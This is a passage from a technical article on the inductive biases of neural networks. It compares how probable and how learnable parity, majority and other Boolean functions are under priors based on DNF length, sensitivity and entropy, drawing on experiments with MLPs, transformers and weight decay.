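No balanced function is less probable than parity in this network. The network can compute any function with 64 ones by using one neuron for each of those rows, in any of 64! orders. This is the only way it can compute parity, because no two of parity's ones are neighbors. Every other balanced function except parity's negation has at least one pair of neighboring ones, which gives the network additional ways to compute it. Every patternless table with 64 ones is therefore more likely than parity. In this network at least, having a short description in words does not make a function more probable.

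The result depends on the language of conditions. A ReLU network with unrestricted weights can compute seven-input parity with seven hidden neurons instead of 64. If s is the number of inputs equal to 1, the sum

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … + 2 ReLU(s − 6)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. But the existence of a compact solution does not make it probable, because the weights must balance closely enough for the sum to alternate seven times.

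There is little evidence on parity's prior probability in ordinary networks. A single neuron never computes parity, and the simplicity bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to their network is so low for parity that 10^10 draws would be expected to produce it less than once. In the wide one-hidden-layer network whose Fourier weights were given earlier, the parity term has a quarter or less of the weight it would have under an entropy-only prior. Parity is more likely in very deep tanh networks with large weights, where its probability approaches 2^-64, or 5 × 10^-20. But every other odd function is equally likely there, so this is not a preference for structure either.

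### What weight decay adds

Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. In the discrete network it directly penalizes the number of literals. Mingard shows that, for a learner that samples from the prior and keeps only functions that fit the data, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of each function by approximately

e^(−λK), where K is its DNF length.

The approximation assumes that the smallest set of weights for each function dominates the total.

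He tested this on seven inputs with 128 hidden neurons and between 16 and 96 training rows. A Monte Carlo procedure changed the weights at random and almost always rejected changes that increased the training error. Without weight decay, the network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. With weight decay at λ = 0.01, it learned to copy a single input perfectly from 64 rows and improved on parities of up to four inputs. For the parity of four inputs, the trained network contained exactly the eight conditions of the shortest list.

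The formula may not fully explain this improvement. At λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 for copying one input and 0.01 for seven-input parity, a small difference compared with gaps of dozens of orders of magnitude in the prior. Part of the gain could come from the penalty's effect on the search.

On seven-input parity, more training data lowered accuracy on unseen rows. Mingard illustrates this with four inputs. Suppose the training set is the eight rows where the first input is 0. The shortest list that fits them computes the parity of the other three inputs, which is wrong on all eight remaining rows. Something similar can happen with a random training set. The learner shortens a condition by dropping a literal, which extends the condition to a neighboring row. Under parity, that row always has the opposite label. With more labeled rows, an unseen row more often has a labeled neighbor whose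 label the learner may wrongly extend to it.

Mingard also trained ordinary ReLU networks of the same width with stochastic gradient descent. The results were similar except on parities of many inputs, which the ordinary networks learned more easily. He attributes this to a slightly weaker simplicity bias. Another possible reason, suggested by the compact ReLU solution above, is that parity is less complicated for a ReLU network than its DNF length implies.

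### Learning parity on half of the inputs

Networks can learn parities of many inputs when they have enough data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks. In each task, the label was the parity of a hidden half of the input bits.

Both architectures learned the parity of eight out of 16 bits with perfect test accuracy from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. With ten times as many examples, the MLP reliably learned the parity of 11 out of 22 bits. An entropy bias cannot explain this, since the targets are balanced, and a smoothness bias does not explain much of it either. The parity of eight out of 16 bits has an average sensitivity of 8, the same as a random table, so copying the labels of nearby examples would not help a learner much.

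The transformer's failures were failures of optimization, which shows why one can't read a prior directly from training results. When limited to 10,000 updates, the transformer did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. When every example was new, it failed on parities with more than 10 bits. With 18 bits and 80,000 examples, its accuracy on its own training data was only 51 percent after 10,000 updates, but after 100,000 it reached 100 percent on both training and test data.

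Paren also gave some training examples labels that contradicted the parity. Transformers handled this noise better than MLPs, which often memorized the noisy examples, but transformers did worse on parities of many bits. He attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and were trained with weight decay, dropout and a different learning rate.

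### When a smoother function fits the noise

*Trapped by simplicity* instead adds noise to the inputs, flipping each bit independently with some probability while keeping the original label. It then tests whether a network trained on this data learns the function that produced the labels. Transformers did well when the target was the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40. With modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

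But transformers usually failed when the target was a random function of a few bits, even though their predictions on noisy data were close to optimal. For such targets, the best predictor on noisy inputs is often a smoother function than the target, so a network that learns this smoother function does well on the noisy data but has the wrong rule.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions. If each bit flips with a probability below one half, an even number of flips is always more likely than an odd number, so the noisy input's parity is still the best guess of the original parity, and no smoother function predicts it better. Transformers' success on parity is therefore compatible with a preference for smoothness.

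Fitting the noisy data well could produce low sensitivity even if the network had no bias toward it. To test for a bias, the researchers constructed tasks in which an incorrect, simpler function was about as accurate on noisy data as the target. Transformers learned the simpler function, but could avoid this when the training loss also penalized high-sensitivity solutions.

### Structure or smoothness

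The dispute is partly about what "simplicity" means. A review in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* counts low sensitivity as a form of simplicity, along with low entropy, and concludes that all the evidence points to the same bias. Smooth functions are simpler than typical functions on most measures, but some simple functions are not smooth, and a general bias towards simplicity should favor those too.

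The evidence about the prior mostly supports the narrower account. Yang and Salman's result implies that the prior of a very wide network treats all parities of the same number of inputs alike, including the 12,870 parities of eight bits out of 16, so it does not favor a function built from one of them over a function that mixes thousands. In the discrete network, the exact counts are also higher for smooth functions than for rougher ones with equal or shorter rules.

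Results on training are consistent with this. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) connects the error of gradient descent on Boolean functions to noise sensitivity, a measure of how often random flips of the input bits change the output. It also describes certain networks that learn low-degree terms before higher-degree ones, though not every architecture and task shows this pattern.

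A truth table with a short description can also be hard for a network if its pattern is unrelated to individual inputs. One example repeats the string 01001 until all 128 rows are full. Its LZ complexity is low, but its DNF length is not, because a pattern that repeats every five rows does not line up with the binary digits of the row number. Mingard included such tables among his training targets and considers them a reason to prefer DNF length to LZ complexity.

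The best evidence for a broader preference is that both of Paren's architectures found the parity of eight hidden bits, even though a vast number of other functions also fit the 8,000 examples. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) report another case in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*. They trained convex networks on targets whose conditions share no inputs. Gradient methods found compact solutions in which individual neurons matched individual conditions, although many networks without this property also had zero training error.

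Both results concern trained networks, so the structure could come from training rather than from the prior. This seems likely for Paren's parities, because the prior of a very wide network does not especially favor them. The prior of a network of ordinary width could favor such functions more strongly, but the published samples do not show this.

A forum post, *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, gives a reason to expect that the prior itself favors a broader class of functions. A layered network computes a composition of functions, one per layer. The number of weight settings that produce a function f is therefore a sum over all the ways to split f into layers, where each term is the product of the numbers of settings for each layer. Functions that split in many ways should be more probable. Parity splits in very many ways, since a network can compute the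 parity of any group of inputs first and combine the results later.

The formula is sound, but it does not establish that conclusion. Each split is weighted by the number of weight settings that produce it, so a function with many rare splits can be less probable than one with a few common splits. Constant functions split most easily, because a layer that ignores its input can follow any other layer. The argument therefore supports an entropy bias at least as well as a preference for structure, and it has no experimental support.

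Mingard concludes that no single ranking of functions by complexity can hold for all architectures. The majority of seven inputs and the parity of three would make a good test for ordinary networks. Both are balanced, but the majority is smoother, with an average sensitivity of 2.19 compared with 3. The parity has a much shorter list, with 12 literals compared with 140. A prior that favors smoothness should therefore make the majority more probable, and one that favors short lists should make the parity more probable.
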